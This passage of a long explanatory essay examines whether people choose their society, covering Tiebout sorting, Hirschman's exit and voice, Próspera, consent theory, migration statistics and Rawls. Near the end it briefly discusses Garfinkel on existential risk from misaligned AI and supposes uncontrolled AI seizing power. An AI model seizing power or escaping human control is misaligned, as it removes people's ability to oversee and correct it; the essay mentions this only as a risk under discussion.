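Upton votes two to one for the service, and Netherby two to one against it. The Adlers and the Bakers gain $1,500 between them and the Costas lose $700, so the six households are $800 better off in total. If moving is free, the Costas go to Netherby and the Dunns go to Upton, and the total gain rises to $1,900 without anyone changing their mind. Stoddard's *Charles M. Tiebout, A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures, 1956* describes this outcome, in which neighbours value public services similarly and nobody could do better by moving again.

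No single decision for all six households could do as well. If the towns merged, the vote would be a tie. Adding up the benefits, as Harsanyi's formula does, would favour going without the service, for a total gain of zero, because the six households value it at $5,900 altogether and it would cost them $6,000. This is probably the strongest point in Tiebout's favour. Arrow and Harsanyi asked how to get one answer from people who disagree, which is unnecessary when those people can sort themselves into different towns.

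If moving costs the equivalent of $500 a year, the Costas still go, because they save $700. The Dunns would gain only $400, so they stay, even though they voted against Netherby's policy. Their staying shows only that moving would cost them more than they would gain, not that they agree with the policy. If moving costs $800, the Costas stay too and keep paying for buses they hardly use.

When moving is equally hard for everyone, the people with the mildest complaints are the first to stop moving. In reality it is harder for some than for others, and a family that looks after a grandmother next door may stay despite serious complaints. Measuring wants in dollars can also understate them, since a poor household may badly want the library and still be unable to give up $500 for it.

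Moving can also discipline officials. *The Efficiency and Equity of Tiebout in the United States* (2006) sets out the argument that towns whose planners waste money will lose residents, as bad firms lose customers, and that new towns may form for people who don't suit any existing one. The result would resemble economists' first welfare theorem, which states that under ideal competition nobody can gain further without somebody else losing. In the example, once the Dunns live in Upton, its officials can waste up to $400 of each household's money before the Dunns leave. If leaving costs $500, they can waste up to $900.

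### What tests of sorting found

In 1969 Wallace Oates ran the first well-known test, comparing house prices in 53 New Jersey towns. Houses sold for more where schools spent more and for less where property taxes were higher. *The Tiebout Model at Fifty* (2006), a collection edited by William Fischel, honours him for giving the theory empirical content. His result suggests that buyers notice what towns offer, but it doesn't show that towns offer what people want, since buyers would also pay extra for the least bad of several poor schools.

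Spencer Banzhaf and Randall Walsh studied moves more directly in *Do People Vote with Their Feet?* (2008). They found that California neighbourhoods where the air became cleaner grew more densely populated, as the theory predicts.

The results are less favourable over longer periods. In *Assessing the Importance of Tiebout Sorting* (2003), Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf reasoned that if people move mainly for taxes and services, towns should have become more different from one another as moving became cheaper. Moving became much cheaper in America between 1850 and 1990, yet counties became more alike in both their policies and their residents, as did the towns in their samples. People do respond to local services, but jobs, family and other attractions seem to have mattered more to the overall pattern.

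Tiebout's assumption that everyone knows what every town offers is plainly false, but that may not matter much. Shops keep prices down for all their customers because a few compare prices. *Establishing the Micro Foundations of a Macro-Level Theory* applies this idea to towns, and uses a survey of over 500 households to argue that a minority of well-informed movers may be enough to make towns compete. Less informed residents then benefit too, provided they want roughly what the informed movers want. For example, a town competing for well-informed couples without children may neglect the playgrounds that other families want.

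### One vote or one move

The legal scholar Ilya Somin argues in *Free to Move* (2020) that moving is a better way to choose a government than voting, because one vote almost never decides an election, whereas a person who moves decides which government she lives under. Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin estimated that the average American voter had about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election. At those odds, if the right winner would be worth $10,000 to a voter, her vote is worth about a sixtieth of a cent. She therefore has little reason to spend an evening reading about tax policy before she votes, but the same evening could save her from an expensive mistake if she is choosing between two states to live in.

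Somin's best evidence is the Great Migration, in which millions of black Americans left the South in the twentieth century. Many had little schooling, and Southern governments tried to keep them from voting. They still learned from relatives and newspapers that conditions were better in the North, and moved there.

A vote is worth more to someone who cares about other people. If the better candidate would bring each of 300 million Americans $100, the total is $30 billion, and a 1 in 60 million chance of securing it is worth $500. Somin's argument also concerns which existing place a person gets, not what those places are like. If neither Upton nor Netherby ran evening buses, nobody could get one by moving between them.

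### A world of communities anyone may leave

Robert Nozick applied the idea of free movement to whole ways of life. In the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, he asks readers to imagine that they can create any world they like and live in it, but that everyone they put there can do the same. If a woman creates a world where everyone serves her, the others will soon leave for a world they create without her. A world lasts only if none of its inhabitants can imagine another they would rather live in. Nobody in a lasting world can exploit the other inhabitants, because they could leave.

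Nozick thought that people differ too much for any one kind of life to be best for all of them. He concluded that the nearest thing to utopia is a framework in which people can found communities, seek members, and try out many kinds of life. Communities that fail lose their members. A community may abolish private property or forbid alcohol because its members could have joined a different one, but Nozick thought a state had no right to do either. The framework itself is his minimal state, which protects people from force and fraud and does little else.

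Chandran Kukathas starts from freedom of conscience. In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003) he pictures a free society as a group of islands in a sea of mutual toleration. Nobody may force people to stay in an association whose way of life they reject, but outsiders, including the state, may not reform an association because they disapprove of how its members live. For Kukathas, a person can be free to leave even when she would lose a great deal by leaving, and her community has no duty to make leaving easier or to tell her about the alternatives. The scheme is therefore very tolerant of groups but can be hard on people inside them, especially in closed minority communities.

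The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander wanted more protection for the people inside each community. His essay *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014) imagines a wizard who reveals an uninhabited archipelago and gives a free ship to any group of like-minded friends large enough to start a colony. Conservative Christians settle one island and lesbian separatists another. Alexander then asks what happens to a Christian couple's daughter who never chose their island and turns out to be an atheist and a lesbian.

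Alexander's answer is a common government above all the islands. It stops the islands from attacking one another and deals with harms that spread between them, such as pollution. It keeps an office on every island where anyone who wants to leave can get a free ticket out, and it severely punishes any community that tries to stop them. Alexander thinks even this isn't enough for children, who may not know there is anywhere else to go, so the common government also sends teachers to tell every child about the other islands and how to reach them.

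These supports make the choice of an island much more real than it is under Kukathas's scheme. They also require a government stronger than any island, with a budget for tickets and teachers and the authority to override parents. Nobody can leave that government by changing islands, so people in the archipelago could choose most of their rules by moving but would have to settle the rules about moving some other way, presumably by voting or arguing.

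### When leaving weakens complaint

The economist Albert Hirschman asked in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) how leaving and complaining affect each other. He had been puzzled that the Nigerian railways served their customers badly and didn't improve when lorries began to take their business. The customers who cared most about good service switched first, so the railways lost the people most likely to complain. The government covered the railways' losses, so the managers didn't have to worry about lost revenue either. Hirschman expected something similar in state schools if the parents who care most about quality move their children to private ones.

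The same thing can happen in Netherby. At first the Dunns need to persuade only one of their two neighbours to get a majority for the library. Once the Costas arrive, the Dunns need to persuade two of three. The Costas solved their own problem by moving, but they unintentionally made it harder for the Dunns to get a majority.

But people who could leave are also harder to ignore. A council that expects to lose its best taxpayers has a reason to listen to them before they go. Hirschman thought loyalty makes this pressure more effective, because people attached to a place complain for longer before giving up on it, and their threat to leave has more effect.

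He later found a case in which leaving and protesting reinforced each other. For decades East Germany had lost many of its critics to West Germany, which helped to keep the rest quiet. In 1989, thousands left through Hungary within a few weeks. Those who remained saw how many others were unhappy and how weak the government had become, and crowds filled the streets, some of them chanting that they were staying. A council learns very little when a family quietly sells its house, but the East Germans left all at once and in full view, so perhaps their departures themselves worked as a protest.

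### Founding somewhere new

Tiebout and Nozick both assume that people who dislike every existing society can start another. Locke thought they could do it on empty land, but states now claim almost all land. In 1972 a group of American libertarians piled sand on a reef in the Pacific and declared it the Republic of Minerva, and Tonga annexed it within months. In 2019 the Thai navy removed a floating home whose occupants had hoped to live outside any country's territory.

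Other founders have asked a state for permission. In 2009 the economist Paul Romer proposed that developing countries hand over thinly populated areas to new "charter cities" with their own institutions. The best-known result, described in la diaria's *Próspera* (2026), is a zone on the Honduran island of Roatán whose backers include the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen.

The legal basis for these zones was insecure from the start, as ICSID's *Decision on Preliminary Objections under Article 10.20.5 of CAFTA-DR* (2025) recounts. (ICSID is a World Bank centre for arbitration between investors and states.) Honduras passed its first law for such zones in 2011, and the Supreme Court struck it down the next year. According to PeaceLink's *Torna l’offensiva per privatizzare intere porzioni del Paese*, an activist account, Congress then dismissed four of the judges. In 2013 Congress changed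 the constitution and passed a new law allowing zones called ZEDEs. A Delaware company founded Próspera under this law in 2017. Its charter provided for low taxes, its own police and prisons, a private arbitration service and a bill of rights, while Honduras kept control of matters such as defence, foreign relations and elections.

The founders knew that a later government might reverse the policy. In 2021 the company signed an agreement meant to preserve its rules until 2064, or for ten years after any repeal. That November, Xiomara Castro won the presidency after making abolition of the zones a central part of her campaign. Congress repealed the ZEDE law in April 2022, and in September 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that the zones had been unconstitutional from the beginning. Honduras now disputes that the 2021 agreement binds it.

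The company took Honduras to arbitration in December 2022. It first claimed about $10.7 billion, according to La Prensa's *El costo de la incertidumbre*, and later reduced the claim to about $1.6 billion. Honduras left ICSID in 2024, but the case continued. Under a new president, the country signed the convention again in March 2026, and El Heraldo's *Honduras regresa al Ciadi el 16 de agosto* (2026) dates its return to August. In *Procedural Order No 6* (2026), the tribunal refused to decide Honduras's latest objections before hearing the main dispute, and it has not yet ruled whether Honduras owes anything.

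Próspera's firms still operate, but La Prensa's *El futuro de las Zedes sigue pendiente de una solución legal* reports that they no longer have the legal regime that attracted them. The company's chief executive says about 600 firms had registered at the peak, with some 3,500 jobs. In September 2026 the attorney general's office filed a criminal complaint against two men linked to the zone, alleging treason and usurpation of public office because they had continued to act as its officials. El Heraldo's *Próspera propone diálogo con instituciones hondureñas tras denuncia de la PGR* (2026) reports that the company, which is not a party to the complaint, responded by proposing talks with the state.

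Próspera shows that some people will move to a new jurisdiction or do business there if they can, as Tiebout and Nozick would expect. It claims to have more than 1,700 residents from 40 countries, according to la diaria. Próspera also shows how far such a choice depends on a state that the newcomers didn't choose and can't control. Alexander's islands have a common government to protect them, whereas Próspera has had to rely on an arbitration tribunal, and compensation would not restore the zone's charter.

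Hondurans who opposed the zones can fairly say that they chose too, by electing a government that had promised to abolish them. The people of Crawfish Rock, the village beside Próspera, had less say at the beginning. In 2020 they protested that nobody had properly consulted them before the new jurisdiction was set up next to where they already lived.

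## The view that most people cannot choose their society

The people of Crawfish Rock got a new jurisdiction next door without asking for one. Most people are born into their whole society, also without asking, and many philosophers deny that staying there as an adult amounts to choosing it. They argue that leaving is hard, and that people learn most of their tastes and standards from the society they are supposed to judge.

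### Hume's ship and Simmons's boardroom

Locke thought that anyone living in a country tacitly consents to its laws. Hume, in *Of the Original Contract* (1748), compared the poor labourer who can't afford to leave with a man carried aboard a ship while asleep. The man stays because he would drown if he jumped, so it would be absurd to infer that he freely accepts the captain's authority.

Another of Hume's objections applies to the rich as well. People can consent only to what they think is up to them, and most people believe they owe allegiance to their country because they were born there. A merchant who could leave tomorrow hasn't chosen his nationality if he has never thought of it as a choice. Hume thought the nearest thing to real tacit consent comes from a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its government and laws. Yet governments relied less on such settlers' loyalty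 than on that of natives who had never chosen.

Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, worked out what would have to be true for staying to count as consent. He starts with a case in which silence clearly does count. A chairman tells his board that the next meeting will be on Tuesday instead of Thursday, asks whether anyone objects, and hears nothing. The members have agreed to come on Tuesday. Simmons thinks silence has this meaning only under five conditions:

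- The situation clearly calls for consent, and the person knows this.
- There is a reasonable period for objecting, and the person knows how to object.
- The person knows when that period ends.
- Objecting is reasonably easy. It would not be if board members had to turn a perfect back handspring to do it.
- Objecting does not have terrible consequences, such as dismissal and prison.

Nobody puts such a question to the residents of modern states, so their silence fails the first three conditions. A government could change that by writing to all its citizens when they turn eighteen, telling them that anyone still in the country a year later will have accepted its authority, and offering to pay the fares of those who want to leave. Joseph Tussman, another philosopher, thought such a clear choice would make residence a sign of consent, even though emigrating is unpleasant. Simmons doubts it,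 because most people value their home, family and friends above everything else, and a free ticket doesn't let them take these along. Losing them may be a small disaster, even for someone whose home is in a tyranny.

Simmons rejects one popular argument on his own side, going back to Hume, that residence can't be consent because spies and gangsters live in a state without consenting to it. Consent is an act rather than an attitude, so a gangster can oppose a government that he has consented to, just as people can break promises they have made. Similarly, a patriot who adores her country may never have done anything that counts as agreeing to it.

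Simmons asks what could oblige people to obey, and that takes more than a choice of where to live. A woman who turns down a job abroad because she likes to see her brother every Sunday has chosen to stay, whether or not she has consented to anything. But as with the Dunns in Netherby, an observer can infer little about what she agrees to from the fact that she stays. In *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, Davis (2017) defends a more modest inference, that we can reasonably presume tacit consent unless evidence overturns the presumption. Evidence that leaving would have meant losing her family or her savings would presumably overturn it, and such evidence exists for a great many people.

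### Three people who might leave

Joseph Raz's account of autonomy in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) provides a more direct test of whether someone has a meaningful choice. Davradou and Wood summarize his three conditions for autonomy in *The Promotion of Individual Autonomy in Environmental Ethics* (2000) as appropriate mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence.

The mental abilities are those a person needs to form plans and carry them out. Independence means that nobody coerces or manipulates the person. Raz used two stories to show what it means to lack an adequate range of options. A man who has fallen into a pit has enough food to live there for the rest of his life, but he can make only trivial choices, about when to eat, when to sleep and whether to scratch his ear. A woman shares a small island with a fierce animal that hunts her, so every choice she makes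 is about staying alive.

Ingrid, the first of three invented people, meets all three conditions. She is a 29-year-old nurse in Bergen, Norway, with savings and good English. She can work in some thirty European countries without a visa, and nobody would punish her for going or staying.

Daniel works on a farm in Malawi and has a wife, two children and a few years of schooling. He knows what he wants and nobody manipulates him. But his realistic options are another farm, the capital, or a journey abroad that he would have to borrow money for and might not survive. Most of his decisions are about feeding his children, so his situation is closer to that of the woman on the island than to Ingrid's.

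Hannah is 19 and grew up in a closed religious community in the United States. She has an American passport and could take a bus to any of a dozen states, so she seems to have far more options than Daniel. But her school taught her almost nothing about life outside, and her parents, who have told her that outsiders are wicked, would never speak to her again if she left. She lacks independence, and perhaps the necessary mental abilities too, if nobody has taught her to compare one way of life with another.

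Raz's test separates these cases well, but it doesn't specify how many options are enough. Wall argues in *Autonomy and Options* that the standard is much more demanding than people usually suppose, and that there is no plausible case for providing an adequate range to every member of a society. Under a strict enough standard, even Ingrid would lack an adequate range, since she can't move to a country with Norway's schools and Portugal's winters. A standard that nobody meets would be of little use here because it wouldn't capture the large difference between her position and Daniel's.

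### Counting those who leave and those who would like to

UN DESA's *International Migrant Stock 2024* (2025), the newest United Nations count, puts the number of international migrants in 2024 at 304 million, or 3.7 percent of the world's population, up from 2.9 percent in 1990. It counts people who live outside their country of birth, or of citizenship where data on birth are missing, whatever their reasons or legal status. A UN migration official quoted in Global Issues' *Migrant deaths climb sharply in 2026, new UN data shows* (2026) was still citing the figure in August.

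Roughly 96 people in 100 live in the country where they were born. The count doesn't measure how many of them wanted to leave, or how many migrants wanted to go. One migrant in six had fled across a border from persecution, war or a similar danger. The count also leaves out people who emigrated and came home. News.at's *Jährliche weltweite Migration hat sich seit 2000 fast verdreifacht* (2026) reports a study in *Nature* which estimates that about 35 million people migrated in 2023, up from 13 million in 2000. The share of people who live abroad at some point in their lives is therefore probably well above 3.7 percent.

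In the polling company Gallup's regular survey, 15 percent of the world's adults said in 2025 that they would like to move permanently to another country if they had the opportunity. Ray and Pugliese, in *Desire to Move Permanently to U.S. at New Low*, estimate that this is about 900 million people, based on interviews with over 144,000 adults in 140 countries. The Chinese answers date from 2023. The share was 33 percent in sub-Saharan Africa and 21 percent in the European Union.

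Far more people would like to emigrate than have done so, but Ray and Pugliese point out that wanting to emigrate is not the same as planning to. Citizens of the European Union can already settle in any other member country, and Spain is the most popular destination among those who say they would like to move. Many of them could go, so either jobs, family and language keep them from moving or the wish is fairly idle. The survey also doesn't show that the other 85 percent have chosen their society, because someone who considered emigrating and decided against it gives the same answer as someone who has never thought about it.

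These wishes also couldn't all come true at once. According to Ray and Pugliese's *How Migration Could Reshape Populations and Labor Forces*, if everyone moved where they wanted to, Canada's adult population would more than triple and Sierra Leone would lose about four fifths of its people aged 15 to 29. The newcomers would find Canada very different from the country they had picked. Even without border controls, the society a person ended up in would depend on where everyone else went.

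People's incomes also depend heavily on the country they live in. In *Global Inequality of Opportunity*, Milanovic (2015) divided each country's population into a hundred groups by household income per head. He found that the country people live in and how income is distributed there account for more than half of the variation in income across the world. The data came from surveys in 118 countries around 2008, according to his World Economic Forum column (2015), in which he calls the advantage of being born in a rich country a "citizenship premium".

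This estimate shows how much income depends on where people live, but not whether they can move, because Milanovic's calculation assumes that nobody migrates. It also doesn't predict what Daniel would earn in Bergen, where he would arrive with little schooling and no Norwegian. The surveys are also getting old. Brookings' *The present and future of global inequality* reports that average consumption in India rose from about a sixteenth of the American level in 2000 to about an eighth now. The share of inequality that country explains has probably fallen since 2008, though few people can make up an eightfold difference by working harder at home.

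### Borders and inherited privilege

The Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives everyone the right to leave any country, but the right to enter only their own. Daniel therefore has the right to leave Malawi, but he needs another state to let him in. His chances of being admitted may be getting worse. Merve Gül Aydoğan Ağlarcı (2026) reports in *UN migration agency report warns restrictive migration policies push migrants onto deadlier routes* that the agency found legal routes have widened for people from richer countries and narrowed for people from poorer ones.

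The political philosopher Joseph Carens argued in "Aliens and Citizens" (1987) that it is unjust for states to keep out people who want to live there. He compared citizenship of a rich democracy to noble birth under feudalism, since people inherit both without earning them and both greatly improve their prospects. He thought anyone who objects to inherited rank should also object when states post armed guards to protect inherited citizenship. He added that liberal states let their own citizens move from one province to another for work, love or religion, and that people have the same reasons for crossing national borders.

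David Miller, who defends immigration controls, replies with an argument close to Raz's. He holds that people have a right to an adequate range of options, not to every option they might like. If Japan turns Ingrid away, she has no complaint, because Norway already offers her enough. Daniel does have a complaint, but rich countries could meet it by helping to improve life in Malawi instead of admitting him. Carens can answer that nobody accepts this reasoning within a country. Oslo may not shut out people from Bergen on the ground that Bergen has enough jobs. And help that takes thirty years to make a difference in Malawi would come too late for Daniel.

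Michael Walzer defended controls on different grounds, arguing that a community can't keep its character unless it has some say over who joins. The projection for Canada gives this argument some force, but it supports a limit on numbers more clearly than it supports the limits that rich countries now impose. Opening the borders, as Carens proposes, would remove an obstacle that people deliberately maintain, but people like Hume's poor labourer would still lack the fare and the language they need to move.

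Hannah's difficulty has nothing to do with national borders. Susan Okin argued in "Mistresses of Their Own Destiny" (2002) that the right to leave a community is often least useful to those who most need it. In many patriarchal groups, girls get less schooling than their brothers, marry earlier and learn to defer to men. By the time a woman has good reason to leave, she may have several children, no qualifications and no money of her own. Kukathas's formal freedom to leave helps her very little. Okin added that women who can't credibly threaten to leave have less say over the rules, as Hirschman would have expected. Many of these women want to keep their family and faith and have the group treat them better. Kukathas could answer that a state strong enough to reform such groups is also strong enough to oppress them, but Okin's description of what leaving requires would still be accurate.

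### The fox and the grapes

Gallup reports that the people most likely to say they want to emigrate are typically those who can move most easily, such as people who are young, unmarried or without children at home. (Among younger American women, though, those who are married are now almost as likely to want to leave as those who are single.) One explanation is that people who are free to move have more to gain. Another is that people tend to stop wanting what they can't have.

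If the second explanation is even partly right, removing barriers would not be enough to give people a choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* distinguishes freedom, which concerns whether people can act on their desires, from autonomy, which concerns whether those desires are independent and authentic.

Jon Elster took the title of *Sour Grapes* (1983) from the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster called this an adaptive preference, one that shifts, without the person intending it, to fit what she can get. He distinguished it from deliberate self-discipline, as when someone who can't afford to travel teaches herself to enjoy her garden. He thought adaptive preferences were a serious problem for anyone who judges a society by how well it satisfies its members' wants. By that measure, the fox loses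 nothing if others eat all the grapes. Likewise, if the residents of a town have given up wanting a library because they have never had one, their combined preferences will count against building one.

Amartya Sen cited a survey by health researchers near Calcutta in 1944, just after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with only 2.5 percent of the widows, although widows were among the most deprived people in Bengal. Martha Nussbaum described malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh without reliable clean water who saw nothing wrong with their situation until they took part in a government programme to raise their awareness. Sen and Nussbaum concluded that one should ask what people are able to do and to be, as well as whether they are satisfied.

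An outsider risks dismissing any preference she dislikes as adaptive. Uma Narayan warned against this, citing accounts of veiled women in Delhi who knew what they lost and gained by veiling. They knew they were under pressure and made a bargain in response. A fairer test is whether a preference would last if the person learned about the alternatives and could take them. Ingrid's attachment to Norway would probably pass. Hannah's attachment to her community might too, but nobody can know while she has so little idea what the alternatives are.

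### Standards learned at home

Ingrid has plenty of information, but she still has to judge it by some standard. Charles Taylor argued in "Atomism" (1979) that people acquire from society the very ability to choose their way of life. A child learns to deliberate by talking with other people, in a language she didn't invent, and she learns from them which aims are worth having. Michael Sandel, in *Liberalism and the Limits of Justice* (1982), criticized Rawls for imagining a self that stands apart from all its aims and picks among them. Sandel thought some attachments are part of who a person is, so she discovers them instead of choosing them. If Taylor and Sandel are right, Ingrid has no neutral standard for comparing Norway with Portugal and relies on ideas about trust, equality and family life that she picked up in Norway.

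This seems true, but values that people didn't choose can still change. Will Kymlicka replied to Sandel that a person can question any one of her aims while relying on the others, even if she can't question them all at once. Suppose Hannah's community teaches her to be honest, and she then discovers that its elders lie to girls about the outside world. She can condemn the lies by the standard of honesty she was taught.

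Philosophers disagree about how much revision is required for autonomy. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* describes a view on which any values can be a person's own, provided she accepts them through reflection free from manipulation, coercion and unacceptable social conditioning. It is hard to say which conditioning is unacceptable, because every upbringing involves some. One plausible test is whether an upbringing makes later revision harder. Ingrid's teachers may have been biased in favour of Norway, but they also taught her to read foreign newspapers, whereas Hannah's school left out nearly everything that could have led her to disagree with it.

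### Choosing who to become

Moving to another society can also change what a person values. L. A. Paul, in *Transformative Experience* (2014), discusses choices whose results one can't imagine beforehand and which alter what one cares about. Her best-known examples are having a child and, more fancifully, becoming a vampire. Emigrating can be like this. Suppose Ingrid has an offer from a hospital in Lisbon, and we could somehow score each life out of ten by her values now and by the values she would have later:

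| Whose values | Life in Bergen | Life in Lisbon |
|---|---|---|
| Ingrid today | 8 | 5 |
| Ingrid after ten years in Bergen | 8 | 4 |
| Ingrid after ten years in Lisbon | 3 | 9 |

By her present values, Ingrid should stay. But whichever life she picks, she will later be glad she picked it, and the Ingrid who lives in Lisbon would be slightly happier with her life than the Ingrid who lives in Bergen. The table doesn't determine which row should count. Paul adds that Ingrid can't fill in the last row herself, since she doesn't know what living in Lisbon for ten years would be like. Paul suggests she ask instead whether she wants to find out who she would become.

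Ingrid could learn something by asking Norwegians who have already moved to Lisbon, but those still there would mostly be the ones who liked it enough to stay. Richard Pettigrew has proposed that people should give some weight to the values of their past, present and future selves and add them up. This applies Harsanyi's method within one life, and it has the same difficulty with comparisons, because a 9 from one of Ingrid's selves may not be comparable to an 8 from another.

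Ingrid's decision is still a choice, though a partial one. People choose careers and spouses without knowing how these will change them, and with values they didn't pick, and hardly anyone concludes that they haven't chosen. Daniel can also make partial choices, such as moving to the capital, changing his church or joining a union, and any of these might alter his life a good deal. But he would remain under the same government and in the same economy, so he wouldn't be choosing a different society. Taylor, Sandel and Paul describe limits that apply to everyone who chooses anything, whereas the barriers to leaving apply far more to Daniel and Hannah than to Ingrid.

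### What people would have agreed to

Rawls accepted that people don't enter a society voluntarily. In *Political Liberalism* (1993) he wrote that the ties of language, culture and history are normally so strong that even a right to emigrate does not make people's acceptance of their government's authority free. In *A Theory of Justice* he had already proposed a substitute for actual choice. He asked what principles people would choose for their society in an imaginary meeting he called the original position. They would know general facts about economics and psychology but not their own class, sex, talents, religion or aims, so no one could tailor the rules to suit herself.

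Rawls thought that people who didn't know what their own place in society would be would choose equal basic liberties and fair access to jobs and offices, and would allow inequalities of income and wealth only if these benefited the worst off. In his view, a society run on such principles comes as close as a society can to being a voluntary scheme.

People in the original position might choose differently, depending on how they handle risk. Suppose two societies each have three classes of equal size, with incomes of 10, 30 and 80 in the first society and 20, 30 and 40 in the second. The average incomes are 40 and 30. Harsanyi thought that someone who might turn out to be anybody should maximise average utility, which favours the first society if each extra unit of income is worth the same to everyone. Rawls thought that with so much at stake, and no basis for estimating the odds, that person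 should choose the second society because its worst-off class has a higher income.

A more basic objection is that an agreement nobody made can't bind anybody. Ronald Dworkin gave the example of a man who owns a painting and doesn't know its value. If someone had offered him 100 dollars for it on Monday, he would have accepted. On Tuesday he learns that it is a masterpiece. Nobody now has a right to buy it for 100 dollars just because he would have sold it on Monday.

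Rawls used the imaginary agreement to work out what follows from conditions that people already accept as fair, for instance that nobody should get better rules because of her class. He didn't claim that it binds them as a promise does. If Ingrid accepts those conditions, they give her a reason to accept the principles, and the story of the meeting is only a way to present that reason. This is a good reply, but it means the original position tests whether a society treats its members fairly, not whether they chose it. Simmons discusses a similar change in Hanna Pitkin's reading of Locke, on which people must obey their government because it has the right qualities, whatever they have agreed to. Denmark might have those qualities as much as Norway does, so they wouldn't explain why Ingrid should owe anything special to Norway.

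Carens used the original position to argue for open borders. He asked what people would choose if they also didn't know which country they belonged to, and concluded that they would insist on the freedom to migrate, because their plans might depend on it. Rawls had assumed a closed society, which people enter by birth and leave by death. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he imagined representatives of whole peoples agreeing on international rules. He thought the main causes of mass migration, such as persecution and hunger, would disappear if every people had decent institutions. Even then, a woman in Malawi might want to move to Bergen to be with someone she loves, and only Carens's version would give her a right to go.

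## Whether anyone chooses the direction a society takes

Even if rich countries opened their borders and Ingrid could settle wherever she liked, she would only be choosing among societies as they are now. She would have almost no say in what Portugal becomes over the next hundred years, and possibly nobody else would have much say either. The invented town turned into a suburb without anyone deciding it should. Several writers have asked whether whole civilisations change this way, and whether anyone could ever steer them.

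### The spread of farming

Guive Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, uses the switch from hunting and gathering to farming as his main example of a change that nobody chose. Farming produces more food from the same land, so farming societies grew larger than bands of foragers and tended to win when the two fought over territory. Over thousands of years the foragers died, moved away or took up farming themselves. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than foragers, and Jared Diamond has called farming humanity's worst mistake. Assadi answers that it wasn't really a mistake, because no one had decided to make the switch. A band could refuse to farm, but it couldn't stop its neighbours from farming and then taking its land.

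Assadi calls a future evolutionary if competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Assadi compares that direction with what the most powerful actors would have picked beforehand if they could. A compromise that leaves everyone a little dissatisfied still counts as chosen, and so does competition that people set up for a purpose, such as elections. An evolutionary future need not be bad, since people might have chosen something worse.

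Competition can also change what the competitors want. Assadi imagines a world in which digital minds do most of the work and can copy and modify themselves. Those that enjoy their work more, or are more afraid of doing it badly, get more work and make more copies of themselves. If the competition stopped, the survivors could choose freely, but they would choose by values the competition had given them.

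Modern history doesn't look much like this, as Assadi admits. Many countries restrict nuclear power more tightly than fossil fuels, although he thinks nuclear power is generally safer and that relaxing the rules would help their economies. Constitutions and religions last for centuries without any obvious competitive advantage. He replies that people can make such choices because they live far above subsistence, and that population could one day catch up with wealth. He also argues that technology has changed too quickly for competition to weed out the practices that do badly at any one stage, but that competition will have time to do so if technology ever stops changing. The first reply is hard to assess while birth rates are falling in much of the world, and both are about a future so distant that the past few centuries provide little evidence.

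Ben Garfinkel, who supervised Assadi's research, applies the same history to the common fear that AI will make humanity lose control of its future. In *A thought on how we describe existential risks from misaligned AI*, he doubts that earlier generations had that control. No one decided that states would grow more complex, that slavery would become common or that disease would spread. He accepts that some groups, such as the early Christians, had a lasting influence. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that vegetarianism has been far more common in India than in China for centuries. Garfinkel agreed that such differences matter, but he thinks technology and economics explain more of the change over very long periods.

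Garfinkel suggests some clearer ways to state the fear. People might have unusually little influence over their own lives, be unusually dissatisfied with the world they live in, or miss a rare chance to take control for the first time. Having little influence over one's own life is very different from losing control of history. He points out that the people in the film *The Matrix*, whom machines keep in a simulated world, may have about as much control over the distant future as hunter-gatherers did, but much less over their own lives.

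### Three ways to escape competition

Assadi thinks humanity could take control of its future under any of three conditions. The most obvious is a world government, which could ban a practice that gives its users an advantage but that almost everyone dislikes.

Another is coordination strong enough to do the same without a common government. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licences and divided the sea into numbered spots. They drew lots for the spots and each moved along by one every day, so everybody got a turn at the good ones. They monitored and enforced the rules themselves. Governments have coordinated in a similar way worldwide to limit CFCs, which damage the ozone layer.

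States find this harder when they can't trust each other to keep an agreement. Suppose two countries agree that the first would have a 60 percent chance of winning a war over some territory, so they give it 60 percent of the territory to avoid the war. The first country is now stronger and may demand the rest. Assadi suggests that countries could deposit large sums that they would forfeit if they broke their word, or jointly build machines to enforce treaties. But each side would have to trust the machine. In 2015, entrants in a programming contest had to write software for inspecting nuclear warheads that looked innocent but let fakes pass. The winning program could approve an object containing very little fissile material.

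The last condition is a strong defensive advantage, which makes agreement unnecessary. A society that can hold off its rivals without copying them can live as it likes. The Andaman Islanders probably remained hunter-gatherers because farmers had no ships that could reach them. Próspera had no such protection against a change of government in Honduras.

### A minimum probability

If none of these conditions holds, it is difficult to see what would prevent an evolutionary future. Someone who thinks that nothing would can calculate a minimum probability for one:

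$$P(E) \ge P(\text{no } G) \times P(\text{no } C \mid \text{no } G) \times P(\text{no } D \mid \text{no } G \text{ and no } C)$$

Here E is an evolutionary future, G is a world government, C is strong coordination and D is a strong defensive advantage. The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose the chance of having no world government is 0.6. If there is none, the chance of having no strong coordination is also 0.6, and if both are absent, the chance of having no strong defensive advantage is 0.7. These figures are invented, and Assadi doesn't argue for any particular ones. Multiplying them gives a 0.252 chance of an evolutionary future, or about one in four.

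This figure is a minimum because the future could be evolutionary even if one of the conditions held. For example, a world government might know too little about the effects of its policies to choose anything. The figure also assumes that humanity doesn't die out and that uncontrolled AI doesn't seize power first. If there is a 10 percent chance that either happens, the minimum falls to about 0.227.

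Assadi argues that only someone with very confident beliefs can dismiss the possibility. Someone who kept the first two figures would have to be more than 97 percent sure of a defensive advantage to bring the result below 1 percent.

The argument is easiest to attack by denying that competition always wins when all three conditions fail. Restrictions on nuclear power suggest that countries can sometimes ignore competition, at least for decades. If the chance of an evolutionary future in that situation is only one half, the minimum drops to 0.126. The probabilities also depend on the period they cover. People may have many thousands of years to form a world government, so the chance that they never do could be well below 0.6. But the government would have to last. Assadi notes that if one broke up after a million years, it would have ruled for a tiny fraction of the time the earth can still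 support life.

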